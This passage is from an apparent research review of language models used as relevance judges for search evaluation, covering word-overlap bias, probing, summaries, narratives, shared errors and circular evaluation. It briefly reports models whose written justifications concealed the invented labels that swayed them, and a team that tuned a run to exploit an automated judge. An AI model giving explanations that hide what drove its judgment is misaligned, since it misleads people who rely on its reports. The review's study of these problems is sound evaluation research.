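The two teams also measured different things. BM25 counts how often each word occurs, gives rare words more weight and adjusts for length, and here it also used the words of the topic's description. Alaofi and colleagues added the query once and changed nothing else. The INEX prompt also contained a narrative stating what counts as relevant, which may have made the model rely less on the query's wording. A direct test would insert the query into the irrelevant INEX articles and replace the query's words with synonyms in the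 relevant ones.

### What the model registers before it prints a grade

A model might internally represent a passage as irrelevant and still give it a high grade. *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* (Bernardelle, Mohtadi and colleagues, 2026) looked for this mismatch inside six open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters.

A language model processes its prompt in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. The researchers recorded these numbers just before each model printed its grade for a DL 2020 passage. They then trained linear probes, which are simple formulas that weight the numbers, to predict the assessor's grade. They trained the probes on some queries and tested them on others. The table compares the models' printed grades with the probes' predictions, using a kappa that penalises large errors more than small ones.

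| | Passages given a 2 or 3 | Kappa of printed grades | Kappa of probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 0.430 | 0.395 |
| Qwen3-8B | 31% | 0.439 | 0.427 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27% | 0.419 | 0.443 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53% | 0.255 | 0.322 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 53% | 0.242 | 0.321 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 58% | 0.239 | 0.393 |

The assessors gave a 2 or 3 to only 15% of the passages. For the three models that overrated passages most, the probe agreed clearly better with the assessors than the printed grades did. These models therefore contained information about relevance that their grades did not reflect.

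The comparison favours the probes because they learned from human grades how common each grade is, and the models did not. Some of the improvement may come only from a stricter threshold. A successful probe doesn't prove that the model represents meaning, since the number of words shared by the query and the document would also help predict the grade.

The probes worked poorly in early layers and best in middle to late ones, after the model had combined the query with the passage. But *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that errors caused by overlapping words peak in the middle layers and can persist after training to follow instructions. Bernardelle and colleagues found that a probe trained in one language partly worked in others. The probe therefore can't depend on particular English words, but it could still depend on word overlap between query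 and passage, which can be high in any language.

### Length and summaries

Yu and colleagues also tested whether the form of a passage matters when its meaning stays the same. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash put passages in the active or passive voice, or make them shorter or longer. They kept only the versions that Gemini confirmed had the same meaning, and each judge then graded them again.

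Active and passive versions of a passage got nearly the same grades. Shortening a passage lowered its grade with all four judges. Lengthening tended to raise low grades and sometimes lowered high ones.

The result for longer passages may be partly noise. A grade of 0 can only rise and a grade of 3 can only fall, so any rewriting that made the grades less stable would produce some of this pattern. The drop in grades for shorter passages is harder to explain as noise, but it may be justified in some cases, because a summary can keep the general meaning and lose the one detail that answers the query.

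*The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (Mohtadi, Roitero and colleagues, 2025) tested summaries as a way to save money. GPT-4o condensed each document to at most about 80 or 120 tokens without seeing the query. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B then graded the summaries and the full documents with the UMBRELA prompt. The table shows how many documents got a 0.

| | DL 2019 | DL 2020 | TREC 2024 RAG |
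|---|---|---|---|
| **Assessors** | 55% | 68% | 37% |
| **GPT-4o** | | | |
| Full document | 47% | 57% | 21% |
| 120 tokens | 50% | 60% | 26% |
| 80 tokens | 50% | 61% | 26% |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | | | |
| Full document | 47% | 54% | 21% |
| 120 tokens | 55% | 63% | 36% |
| 80 tokens | 55% | 30% | 13% |

GPT-4o graded slightly more strictly with summaries. It had been too lenient, so this brought its grades closer to the assessors', but its agreement with them on single documents barely changed. Tau for nDCG@10 rose from 0.89 to 0.92 on DL 2019 with the shorter summaries and stayed at 0.94 on DL 2020.

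Llama's scores were erratic. On DL 2020, it scored 63% of the longer summaries as 0 but only 30% of the shorter ones. A difference of at most 40 tokens can hardly have made so many passages relevant, so the small model must have been reacting to something other than their content.

The two TREC DL collections are a weak test of summarising because their passages are already short. The 80-token summaries reduced the text sent to the judge by only 3% and 7%. Documents in the 2024 RAG track averaged 363 tokens, and summaries reduced the text by 42%. GPT-4o's weighted kappa for these documents was 0.49 with or without summaries, which is encouraging. But Mohtadi and colleagues had no runs for that track, so the effect of summarising on system rankings is unknown for the collection where it shortened the text most.

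### Marking the relevant text

Saha and colleagues also checked whether models find the same parts of an article that the INEX assessors highlighted. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini the 10,329 relevant articles from both collections, with the query's description and narrative, and asked the models to copy out the relevant text. Each prompt contained six worked examples.

Precision is the share of the text the model highlighted that the assessor also highlighted. Recall is the share of the assessor's highlighted text that the model also highlighted. If an assessor highlights 2,000 characters of a 10,000-character article and a model highlights 5,000, including 1,600 of the assessor's, the model's precision is 32% and its recall is 80%. Highlighting the whole article would raise its recall to 100% but lower its precision to 20%.

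The researchers tried three sets of worked examples, drawn from short, medium and longer articles. The table gives the averages over all articles, with precision first and recall second.

| Worked examples | Llama, 2009 | GPT-4.1-mini, 2009 | Llama, 2010 | GPT-4.1-mini, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short articles | 56%, 67% | 62%, 72% | 52%, 65% | 61%, 75% |
| Medium articles | 51%, 61% | 61%, 67% | 46%, 60% | 61%, 70% |
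| Longer articles | 52%, 71% | 58%, 81% | 47%, 70% | 53%, 84% |

Recall was higher than precision throughout, largely because the models marked too much text. With examples from longer articles, Llama marked more than half of the article in 81% of cases for 2009 and 70% for 2010. GPT-4.1-mini marked more text than the assessor in 72% of the 2010 articles. With examples from short articles, it marked less text, and in about half of the 2009 cases it marked less than the assessor. It also replied that an article contained nothing relevant in up to 7% of the 2009 cases.

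The models have lower precision on long articles with little relevant text partly because precision depends on how much of the article is relevant. Marking text at random would give a precision of about 5% in an article that is 5% relevant and 50% in one that is half relevant, so the same precision can reflect very different skill.

The models were also less precise when the relevant text was scattered across an article. About two thirds of the relevant articles had a single highlighted passage. In the 2009 collection, GPT-4.1-mini's precision was 62% for these articles and 50% for articles with several separate passages. Llama's was 55% and 47%, respectively.

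Saha and colleagues then selected the articles on which neither model had ever exceeded 20% precision. On these articles, the two models averaged 4% to 8% precision, and GPT-4o-mini averaged 15% to 25%. The researchers attribute the difference to GPT-4o-mini's better reasoning, but almost any third model would look better on cases selected because the first two had failed. GPT-4o-mini's precision rose to 34% for 2009 and 29% for 2010 when the examples it was given came from queries whose relevant text made up a small share of the article.

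Larger models have similar trouble in a related task. In *The Critical Role of Aspects in Measuring Document Similarity* (2026), models had to find the sentences in a document that concern a given aspect. The best models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, succeeded only about 38% to 40% of the time. Success was highest in documents of up to 25 sentences and fell sharply in those with more than 100.

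Little is known about how well two INEX assessors agreed on which text to highlight, so these figures cannot be compared with human performance.

### Right for the wrong reason

A model can label a document correctly for a reason unrelated to relevance. One INEX query was for images of sunflowers painted by Vincent van Gogh, and its narrative required the article to show such an image. The models received only text. A model that accepts articles because they mention van Gogh and sunflowers could label some correctly, but it would also accept an article about the paintings that shows none of them.

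This matters most when someone uses a judge on a new collection. Suppose a judge accepts every passage that contains all of the query's words. Each collection below has 40 relevant and 60 irrelevant passages.

| | Collection used for testing | New collection |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant passages with all the words | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Irrelevant passages with all the words | 6 of 60 | 30 of 60 |
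| Same label as the assessor | 90% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.79 | 0.00 |

The judge works the same way in both collections, but a document's use of the query's words is a good sign of relevance in the first and no sign of it in the second, perhaps because searchers there use everyday terms and the documents use technical ones. This difference can't be predicted from the excellent kappa on the first collection.

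Asking the model to explain its judgment is not a reliable check. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compared pairs of responses that researchers had given invented labels. Both models favoured responses labelled as written in 2025 over those labelled 1950, and responses labelled as having a human author over those with an unknown one. Their written justifications never mentioned the labels. The task was not search, but a relevance judge's explanation could also leave out the influence of the query's words.

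Highlighting is better evidence because researchers can compare it with what an assessor marked. It is still indirect, because Saha and colleagues asked for labels and highlights in separate requests, and a model may not have based its label on the text it later marked. Insertion tests avoid this problem because researchers change the document and check whether the grade changes. Tests that use nonsense passages also need no new human labels, so anyone can run them on a new collection's queries before relying on a judge.

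## What the model is not told about the searcher's need

A language model can misjudge a passage's relevance because it lacks information about what the searcher wanted, or because it misuses the information it has. Both errors look like limited contextual understanding, but a fuller statement of the searcher's need can correct those caused by missing information and does little for those caused by misuse.

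In most experiments on TREC DL, the model sees only a short query, so the results don't separate errors caused by missing information about the searcher's need from errors of judgment. Researchers can separate them by giving the model the missing information and checking whether its grades improve. The experiments suggest that both kinds of error are common. More detail about the need tends to make models stricter and can bring their grades closer to those of assessors, but models given full narratives still misjudge many documents.

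### One query, three judges

A traditional TREC topic has a title that serves as the query, a description that restates it in a sentence, and a narrative that sets the limits of relevance. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Robust04, a 2004 TREC collection. The title is "hubble telescope achievements", and the narrative restricts the topic to scientific achievements and excludes documents that discuss only the telescope's shortcomings and repairs.

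Suppose a teacher typed this query while preparing a lesson for ten-year-olds. The teacher, the passages and the labels in this table are invented.

| Passage | Searcher | Assessor with the narrative | Model with only the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simple account of how Hubble helped to measure the age of the universe | Relevant | Relevant | Relevant |
| A technical paper on the same measurement | Not relevant | Relevant | Relevant |
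| The story of the astronauts who repaired the telescope in orbit | Not relevant | Not relevant | Relevant |

The model marks the repair story as relevant because repairing a telescope in orbit is also an achievement, and a careful person who saw only the query might do the same. The narrative contains the information needed to correct this error, so a model that still marked the story as relevant after reading the narrative would be misusing information.

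For the technical paper, the model's label matches the assessor's, so an experiment would count it as correct. Comparing models with assessors cannot reveal this kind of error, because neither was told that the readers are ten years old.

In Robust04, the assessors wrote the topics they judged, so the searcher and the assessor were the same person. In TREC DL, neither the assessor nor the model has a narrative.

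### Narratives written by models

Queries from search logs come without narratives, and writing them by hand is slow. In *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments*, Keller, Fröbe and colleagues (2026) instead gave models some evidence about the searcher's need and had them write a topic, made up of a title, a description and a narrative. A relevance judge then used the topic to grade documents.

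The researchers tried seven prompts. Four contained the query, either alone or with relevant documents, non-relevant documents or both. The other three contained the same three combinations of documents without the query. Human assessors had labelled the example documents, and the number of each kind ranged from one to five.

Four open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Qwen3-30B, produced more than 50,000 topics and 1.7 million document judgments for Robust04, DL 2019 and DL 2020. The table shows how well gpt-oss-120b agreed with the assessors, measured by kappa on the full grading scale.

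| What the judge received | Robust04 | DL 2019 | DL 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official TREC topic | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Topic written from the query alone | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| From the query and one non-relevant document | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| From the query and one relevant document | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| From the query and one document of each kind | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| From the query and five documents of each kind | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.46 |

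For TREC DL, the official topic is just the query. A topic that a model wrote from the query alone did not clearly improve on the query, probably because the model could only spell out its own guess about the need. Kappa rose by about 0.05 when the model also saw one relevant and one non-relevant document, so most of the improvement depended on human labels. This fits Gienapp and colleagues' view that a judge needs expertise in the specific topic, which generic instructions do not provide.

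The official Robust04 topics include a human-written description and narrative, and gpt-oss-120b did much better with these than with any model-written version. The gap was smaller for Qwen3-Next, which had a kappa of 0.56 with its best model-written topics and 0.60 with the human ones. The comparison did not include the bare query, so it does not show whether a model-written narrative is better than none.

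The added text also made the judges stricter. With only the query, the four models gave 71% of the DL 2019 passages and 63% of the DL 2020 passages a grade of 1 or higher. Adding a model-written description and narrative lowered these shares to 60% and 51%, still above the assessors' 44% and 32%.

The longer topics reduced the overrating of irrelevant passages, but the judge also denied high grades to many passages that deserved them. The usual TREC rule counts only grades 2 and 3 as relevant. Given just the query, gpt-oss-120b gave one of these grades to 29% of the DL 2019 passages, close to the assessors' 27%. It did so for only 11% when given a topic written from the query alone, and for 18% when the topic was written from the query and one example document of each kind.

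The four models' labels agreed more when the models had the full topic. Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two judges, rose from 0.39 to 0.43 on DL 2019 and from 0.43 to 0.49 on DL 2020. A narrative based on a wrong guess could also increase agreement, so the rise does not show that the labels were more accurate.

Keller and colleagues then tested whether the judgments would be fair to a new search system, which may return documents that no earlier system found. For each research group, they removed the documents that only that group's runs had contributed, ranked all the systems again and compared the two rankings. For nDCG over the top 1,000 results, the average rank correlation rose from 0.76 to 0.78 on DL 2019 and from 0.88 to 0.91 on DL 2020 when the judges had the full topic instead of the query alone. For nDCG@10, the correlation was already above 0.98 with the query alone.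 These figures measure how stable the rankings are, not whether they match the rankings from human grades.

### Why a narrative can help without matching the human one

A model-written narrative can improve a judge's labels even if it describes a different need from the searcher's, as long as it divides the judged documents in much the same way. For the Hubble query, a model might write that relevant documents describe discoveries made with the telescope, and that documents about its construction or cost are not relevant. A judge that followed this narrative would reject the repair story, even though the narrative doesn't mention repairs.

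The model-written topics for Robust04 were only moderately similar to the human-written ones, and the narratives were the least similar part. Keller and colleagues warn that similar judgments do not imply similar needs, so the model-written topics are not evidence of what individual searchers wanted.

Some of the benefit may come from strictness, since any list of exclusions gives a lenient judge reasons to reject documents. The content must matter too, because topics written only from non-relevant documents produced a kappa of at most 0.09 on Robust04. But those topics also replaced the original query, so the result does not show how much a misleading narrative would hurt a judge that still had the query.

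When a query is ambiguous, the model that writes the narrative may settle on a single meaning. If that meaning is wrong, the judge will grade every document against it.

### Which queries cause the most disagreement

Mohtadi and Demartini (2026), in *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis*, looked for the queries on which models and assessors disagree most unevenly. They used existing yes-or-no judgments of DL 2019 and 2020 by GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B and Llama 3.1. They embedded each query and passage jointly and clustered similar pairs without using the relevance labels. The passages for one query could fall into several clusters, for instance because they dealt with different senses of a word.

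Within each cluster, they measured agreement with Gwet's AC1. It has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently:

*p*ₑ = 2 × *q* × (1 − *q*)

*q* is the share of passages that a judge calls relevant, averaged over the two judges. If both judges reject 94 of 100 passages and each accepts three that the other rejects, they agree on 94%. Kappa is nevertheless −0.03, because under its formula they would agree on about 94% by chance. AC1 is 0.94. The choice between kappa and AC1 matters here because many clusters contain almost no relevant passages.

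For each query, Mohtadi and Demartini took the difference between the highest and lowest AC1 among its clusters. They flagged queries for which at least two models had a large difference, generally 0.5 or more, and examined the ten most extreme in each collection. Many of these were requests for a definition. Others were ambiguous, concerned a policy or a professional role, or were about costs. The last column below is an interpretation of their examples.

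| Query | What went wrong | Did the query settle the meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| "nonconformity in earth science" | Models took the word to mean social opposition and misjudged geology passages | Yes |
| "Medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation" | Models rejected passages on Medicare's coverage of breathing machines (CPAP and BiPAP) | Partly; it names Medicare but not its rules |
| "what is a alm" | Models sometimes read "alm" as "alms" | No |
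| "daily life of Thai people" | Models rejected passages that assessors accepted under a broad reading | No |

The geology query is the clearest case of misused context, because the words "earth science" rule out the social meaning. The Medicare query may require knowledge of how the programme defines its terms. For "alm", the assessor had no more information about the searcher than the models did.

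The disagreement on the Thai query may come from an assessor's error as well as from the models' errors. This appears to be the query for which an assessor gave the top grade to a passage about the Thai flag. A model that rejected this passage would arguably be right, but its judgment would still add to the disagreement.

Mohtadi and Demartini attribute the errors to overly strict filtering in some cases and overly general word matching in others. GPT-4o and Gemini mostly erred by rejecting passages that the assessors had accepted. Both explanations are plausible but come from reading examples. An experiment to test them would have to add the missing information, or reword the query, and check whether the labels changed.

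Definitions may also be prominent because they are common in the collections. *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (Mohtadi, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2026) describes the DL 2020 queries as mostly short, factual and definitional, so such queries would probably be common in any top ten. A large difference in AC1 also does not necessarily indicate a special weakness. If a query's obviously irrelevant passages form one cluster and its borderline passages another, agreement will be high in the first cluster and low in the second, whoever the judges are.

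### Searchers and outside assessors

Like the model, human assessors often lack the searcher's context. TREC DL assessors judged strangers' queries, as do the workers search companies hire to label results. When such a person and a model disagree, the disagreement does not show which of them is closer to what the searcher wanted.

Outside assessors can also make the same mistake repeatedly. Thomas and colleagues give the example of navigational queries, which people type to reach a particular website. Assessors who do not recognise such a query give a search engine no credit for returning the site. Collecting more labels from them does not help, because they all share the misunderstanding.

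Thomas and colleagues avoided this problem by using feedback from the searchers themselves. They worked at Microsoft, whose Bing search engine had used language models for most of its offline quality measurements since late 2022. Employees, contractors and members of the public rated results from their own searches as good, neutral or bad, at or near the time of the search. These ratings produced about 2.5 million pairs of a preferred and a less preferred result, in about ten languages. A labeller was right about a pair if it scored the searcher's preferred result higher.

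| Labeller | Accuracy compared with typical crowd workers | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Typical crowd workers | – | 1 |
| Best crowd workers | +19% | 5 |
| Microsoft employees | +24% | 8 |
| GPT-4 | +28% | 1/20 |

GPT-4 predicted searchers' preferences much better than typical crowd workers and slightly better than Microsoft's own staff. When Microsoft retrained parts of Bing's ranking system on GPT-4's labels, relevance improved as much as it normally would in about six months.

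This is good evidence that a model can identify strangers' needs better than hired labellers can, but GPT-4 had advantages that most relevance judges lack. Thomas and colleagues chose its prompt because it agreed best with searchers' feedback. Their test data also included descriptions of what the searchers wanted, and they acknowledge that labels would be less accurate for ordinary logged queries, which have no such descriptions. Nobody outside Microsoft can tell how often GPT-4 was wrong, because the data are private and the published accuracies are only relative.

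### When the model has the context

In a separate experiment on Robust04, Thomas and colleagues measured how much a fuller statement of the searcher's need helps. They had GPT-4 judge 3,000 documents, 1,000 of each relevance grade, using 32 prompts that combined five optional features. They calculated kappa on yes-or-no labels.

Including the narrative raised kappa by 0.06 on average, and including the description raised it by only 0.01. Asking the model to score topicality and trustworthiness before giving an overall grade raised kappa by 0.21. Adding the narrative to the plainest prompt made no real difference, since kappa was 0.37 with it and 0.38 without it. Thomas and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's background knowledge may already have supplied much of what the narratives contained.

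The best prompt, which included the description, the narrative and the separate scores, had a kappa of 0.64. Paraphrasing its instructions produced kappas from 0.50 to 0.72, so the wording mattered more than whether the model knew the searcher's criteria. Even with these criteria, GPT-4 disagreed with the assessor on about 17% of the documents, mostly by rejecting relevant ones.

Newer models make better use of the same topics. When Keller and colleagues reran this prompt with a range of open models, the best reached a kappa of 0.80. The human benchmark is 0.52, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the sample contained far more relevant documents than a normal pool. The models may also have seen some of the human labels in training.

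Models did worse on the INEX articles, although they had narratives there too. Some INEX narratives describe the searcher's purpose, such as preparing a presentation about the Nobel Prize. Saha and colleagues found Llama-3.1-8B far too lenient and the two OpenAI models too strict. They did not test the models without narratives, so the narratives may still have helped. In the *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, models had the same list of subtopics as the assessors. The models' rankings of systems were close to the assessors' over all queries together, but matched less well on individual queries.

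Telling a model what kind of person is judging, rather than what the searcher wants, mainly changes how strictly it grades. Mohtadi, Bernardelle and colleagues gave six models various assessor roles. For the query "should teachers notify parents about state testing?", the role might be a single parent who campaigns for education reform, or a designer of nightclub interiors. Most grades stayed close to those from the standard UMBRELA prompt. When grades changed, the model was usually somewhat stricter or more lenient, and seldom reversed its judgment of a document. Rankings of search systems remained stable with the larger models but varied more with the smaller ones.

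A more direct way to supply context is to show the model what the searcher did. Dewan, Liu and Shah (2025), in *LLM-Driven Usefulness Labeling for IR Evaluation*, used search records in which people had rated how useful each clicked page was to them. The researchers gave the models the query, the page's title and a summary, how long the person stayed on the page, and how satisfied they were with the search, then had the models rate the page's usefulness from 0 to 3. They tested the models on each click separately and on a whole search session at once.

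The table shows the rank correlation between each model's ratings and the searchers' own. The first dataset, THUIR-KDD'19, has longer sessions built around set tasks, and the second, TianGong-QRef, has shorter ones.

| | Longer sessions: single clicks | Longer sessions: whole session | Shorter sessions: single clicks | Shorter sessions: whole session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
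| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.30 |

Access to the whole session helped every model on the shorter sessions but made little difference on the longer ones. No correlation in the table is above 0.38. These models are old by late 2026, and they had only a summary of each page, so current models with the full text might do considerably better.

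The THUIR-KDD'19 data also include relevance grades from outside assessors, which identify pages that an assessor considered relevant but the searcher found useless, and the reverse. Within these groups, the models' ratings barely correlated with the searchers' (−0.13 to 0.19). Dewan and colleagues conclude that models struggle when relevance and usefulness diverge. But the correlations were about as low when the assessor and searcher agreed (0.03 to 0.16). Each group covers only part of the usefulness scale, which would lower the correlation for almost any judge.

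When GPT-4o-mini had the outside relevance grades but no information about the searcher's behaviour or satisfaction, its correlation with the searchers' ratings on the longer sessions was 0.32. Adding that information raised the correlation only to 0.36, and raised Llama 3.3 70B's from 0.33 to 0.37. Either the models made poor use of the information or it revealed little about which pages were useful. Training a simple statistical model on the same data would help to decide between these explanations. If it predicted the ratings much better than the language models did, the language models must have made poor use of the information.

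## Shared errors and circular evaluation

When several language models give a passage the same grade, their agreement is weaker evidence that the grade is right if the models tend to make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes matter even more when search systems also use language models to rank results, because a judge that makes the same mistakes as a system will reward the system for them.

### Three judges that agree

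Three hypothetical relevance judges each label the same 1,000 passages as relevant or not, and each gets 800 right. In the first case, their errors are independent, so one judge's mistake on a passage doesn't make the others any more or less likely to be wrong about it. In the second case, all three are wrong about the same 150 passages, perhaps because these passages repeat the query's words, and each judge makes another 50 errors that the other two avoid.

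| | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 512 | 700 |
| Two right | 384 | 150 |
| One right | 96 | 0 |
| None right | 8 | 150 |
| Unanimous labels | 520 | 850 |
| Share of unanimous labels that are right | 98% | 82% |
| Majority vote right | 896 | 850 |

The judges that share errors are unanimous much more often than the independent judges, but their unanimity is much weaker evidence that they are right. A majority vote raises accuracy from 80% to 90% for the independent judges, but only to 85% for the judges that share errors. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it past 85%, because voting can't correct an error that all the judges make.

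The example also suggests that models may share errors when they agree with each other more often than with assessors. Each independent judge is right on 80% of the passages, but any two of them agree on only 68%. Two judges from the second group agree on 90%.

Fröbe, Parry and colleagues reported this pattern in *Large Language Model Relevance Assessors Agree With One Another More Than With Human Assessors* (2025). Keller and colleagues cite the result as a sign that models may give a biased picture of relevance. According to *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026), the judges in the 2025 study followed the UMBRELA design and favoured search systems that use language models.

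Mistakes by the assessors would also produce this pattern, so it does not prove that the models share errors. If two models each err independently on 10% of passages and an assessor errs on 20%, the models agree with each other on 82% and with the assessor on only 74%. Benescu and de Jong sided with GPT-5.1 against the assessor in some cases, which suggests that assessor mistakes account for some of the gap. To separate the two explanations, a second person would have to judge the disputed passages without seeing either label.

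The gap may also depend on the models. When Keller and colleagues gave four open models only the query, the models agreed with each other about as well as one of them agreed with people (kappa of about 0.4 in both cases). This comparison is rough because the first figure covers four models and the second covers one.

### Soboroff's argument

Soboroff objects to model-made relevance judgments on grounds that hold however accurate the model is. The argument has four steps:

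1. Judging and retrieving are the same task. A search system predicts which documents are relevant, and so does a relevance judge. Even human assessors are predicting, since they are in effect saying that they would use the document in a report they will never write.
2. An evaluation declares one set of predictions to be the answer key and scores the other set against it. Nothing in the mathematics prevents someone from swapping the two and scoring the assessor against the search system.
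3. The highest possible score goes to a ranking that puts everything the key calls relevant ahead of everything else. No ranking can beat that score.
4. A system that is better than the judge must disagree with the judge somewhere, and the evaluation counts each disagreement as the system's error. The better system therefore scores lower than one that merely reproduces the judge's labels.

An example with four passages illustrates the last step. Passages A and B are relevant, and C and D are not, but the judge wrongly accepts C and rejects B. The table shows scores for two systems, where each score is the share of the system's top two passages that are relevant.

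| | Ranking | Score by true relevance | Score by the judge's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect system | A, B, C, D | 100% | 50% |
| System that copies the judge | A, C, B, D | 50% | 100% |

Soboroff adds the premise that developers build search systems from the same leading models that researchers use as judges. When a better model comes out, a system based on it will return relevant documents that the older judge rejected or never saw, and this will lower the system's score.

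In 2001, Soboroff and two colleagues marked randomly chosen documents from TREC pools as relevant and rescored the runs. The new scores made the best systems look like the worst. Aslam and Savell later explained that the random labels had rewarded systems for returning the same documents as other systems. The best systems scored poorly because they found good documents that others had missed, and the worst because they returned bad documents that no others had returned. Soboroff concludes more generally that scoring systems against an answer key made by another system measures how similar they are to that system.

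The four steps show only that a better system loses to a copy of the judge, not that it loses to ordinary systems. Errors that affect all systems alike leave their order unchanged, so the ceiling reverses a ranking only when some systems share the judge's errors more than others do. The harm therefore depends on how closely the systems resemble the judge, which has to be measured.

### Why a human ceiling might be better

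Soboroff concedes that human judgments also limit the performance an evaluation can measure. Assessors make mistakes, and another person with the same information need would judge differently. If a second assessor submitted their own judgments as a run, they would get less than a perfect score. This kind of evaluation therefore cannot detect a system that outperforms people, and Soboroff regards reports of "super-human" results on such benchmarks as measurement error.

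If human and model judges both impose a ceiling, there must be another reason to prefer human judges. One possible reason is that the searcher's opinion defines relevance. Thomas and colleagues treat labels from the person who had the information need as the gold standard, which others can match but never outperform. A ceiling at that level is not a problem, because there is nothing above it to measure. But this argument applies only to collections judged by the searchers themselves. TREC DL assessors judged strangers' queries, and at Bing, GPT-4 predicted searchers' preferences better than hired labellers did. A model's ceiling could in principle be higher than an outside assessor's.

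Dietz (2026) argues in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* that a developer can build an LLM relevance judge into a search system but cannot build in a person, even an outside assessor, in the same reusable way. The systems under test are therefore less likely to share human assessors' errors, which matters more for a fair ranking than how many errors the assessors make. The difference is one of degree, because developers train ranking models on human labels, and Soboroff notes that newer models may have seen TREC's own judgments in training. A system can learn assessors' general habits from this data, but it cannot ask the assessors about a new query.

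Defenders of human judgments can also cite the old finding that disagreements between people barely change the ranking of systems. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) tested whether this holds for newer collections, which have short documents and four relevance grades. They had people rejudge TREC DL 2019 and found that disagreement between assessors still did not affect the ranking of systems, although some models did substantially worse under the new judgments.

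Soboroff allows one exception to the rule against model-made judgments. A model can still measure systems if it has information about relevance that they lack, such as human labels for the topics it is judging. In a 2007 experiment, researchers trained a classifier on some of TREC's human judgments and used it to label unjudged documents, which improved the collection. The classifier's labels drew on human knowledge about each topic. Such a model's advantage may not last, because later systems might do better than the model even without the human labels.

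### Ranking every run with the judge

Several experiments have tested whether judges favour systems that resemble them. Clarke and Dietz cite work by Balog and colleagues (2025), who used the DL 2019 and 2020 collections and found "a clear and substantial bias in favor of LLM-based rankers". The judges were also more lenient than people and had trouble detecting small but statistically significant differences between systems. A preference for model-based rankers is a bias only when the judges place them higher than human labels justify, since such rankers are often better by human standards too.

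Clarke and Dietz simulated the extreme case, in which every system uses the judge. They took the runs submitted to the TREC 2024 RAG track and sorted each run's passages by the grades UMBRELA had already given them, keeping ties in their original order. A program that reorders another system's results is called a re-ranker. They scored the re-ranked runs once with UMBRELA's grades and once with the assessors', and compared the resulting orderings of the runs. "Top" in the table means the top by human grades.

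| Runs compared | Tau, original runs | Tau, re-ranked runs |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | not reported | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | not reported | −0.40 |

Among the top 60 runs, the share of pairs that the two sets of grades ordered differently rose from about 8% to 18%. Twelve runs now had nDCG scores above 0.95 by UMBRELA's grades, which suggests almost perfect rankings, but only between 0.68 and 0.72 by the assessors' grades.

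The inflated scores follow from the third step of Soboroff's argument. Sorting each run's passages by UMBRELA's grades puts them in the ideal order according to those grades, so a run loses points only if it failed to retrieve passages that UMBRELA graded highly. The scores therefore no longer measure how well a system orders the passages it retrieves.

The fall in tau is harder to interpret. A tau of −0.40 among five runs means that seven of the ten pairs were in opposite order, but these runs probably had very similar scores by human grades, which came from only 27 topics. Another group of assessors might also have reordered them. Re-ranking with the same grades also makes all the runs more alike, which would lower agreement between any two judges, human or not. Among the top 20 runs, where reliable judgments matter most to researchers, tau fell only from 0.51 to 0.44. The strongest evidence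 in the simulation is the gap between 0.95 and 0.72, which is far too large to be noise.

Not all real systems rank with the judge that will grade them yet, but one team in the same track showed that an entrant can deliberately do something close to this. Its run placed 5th by UMBRELA's grades and 28th by the assessors' grades.

Clarke and Dietz predict that agreement between models and assessors will decline as developers build judges into their systems in subtler ways. They cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Human and automatic rankings agreed at least as closely in the following year's track as in 2024. But the queries, grading scale and judging models had all changed, so this is at most weak evidence against the prediction.

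### Real gains from the judge

If systems that use a judge really are better, circular evaluation is partly correct in ranking them higher. In Clarke and Dietz's simulation, re-ranking runs with UMBRELA's grades also consistently improved their scores by the assessors' grades. The team behind the adversarial run submitted another run that re-ranked the organisers' baseline with a language-model prompt. This re-ranking moved the baseline from 9th place to 4th by human grades, and from 7th to 3rd by UMBRELA's.

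Dietz accepts that the gains are real but argues that they make the problem worse over time. Researchers validate a judge on existing systems, few of which use such a judge themselves. The good results encourage developers to add one to their systems. More of the next systems therefore use a judge, which makes the judge's grades less reliable for them than for the systems used in validation, and companies may end up deploying inferior systems with high scores. To illustrate the error, Dietz imagines defining the relevant documents as BM25's top 20. BM25 would get a perfect score, but nobody would conclude that it was the perfect search system. The improvement under human grades is therefore a good reason to use the judge for ranking, but it doesn't show that the judge can reliably grade the resulting system.

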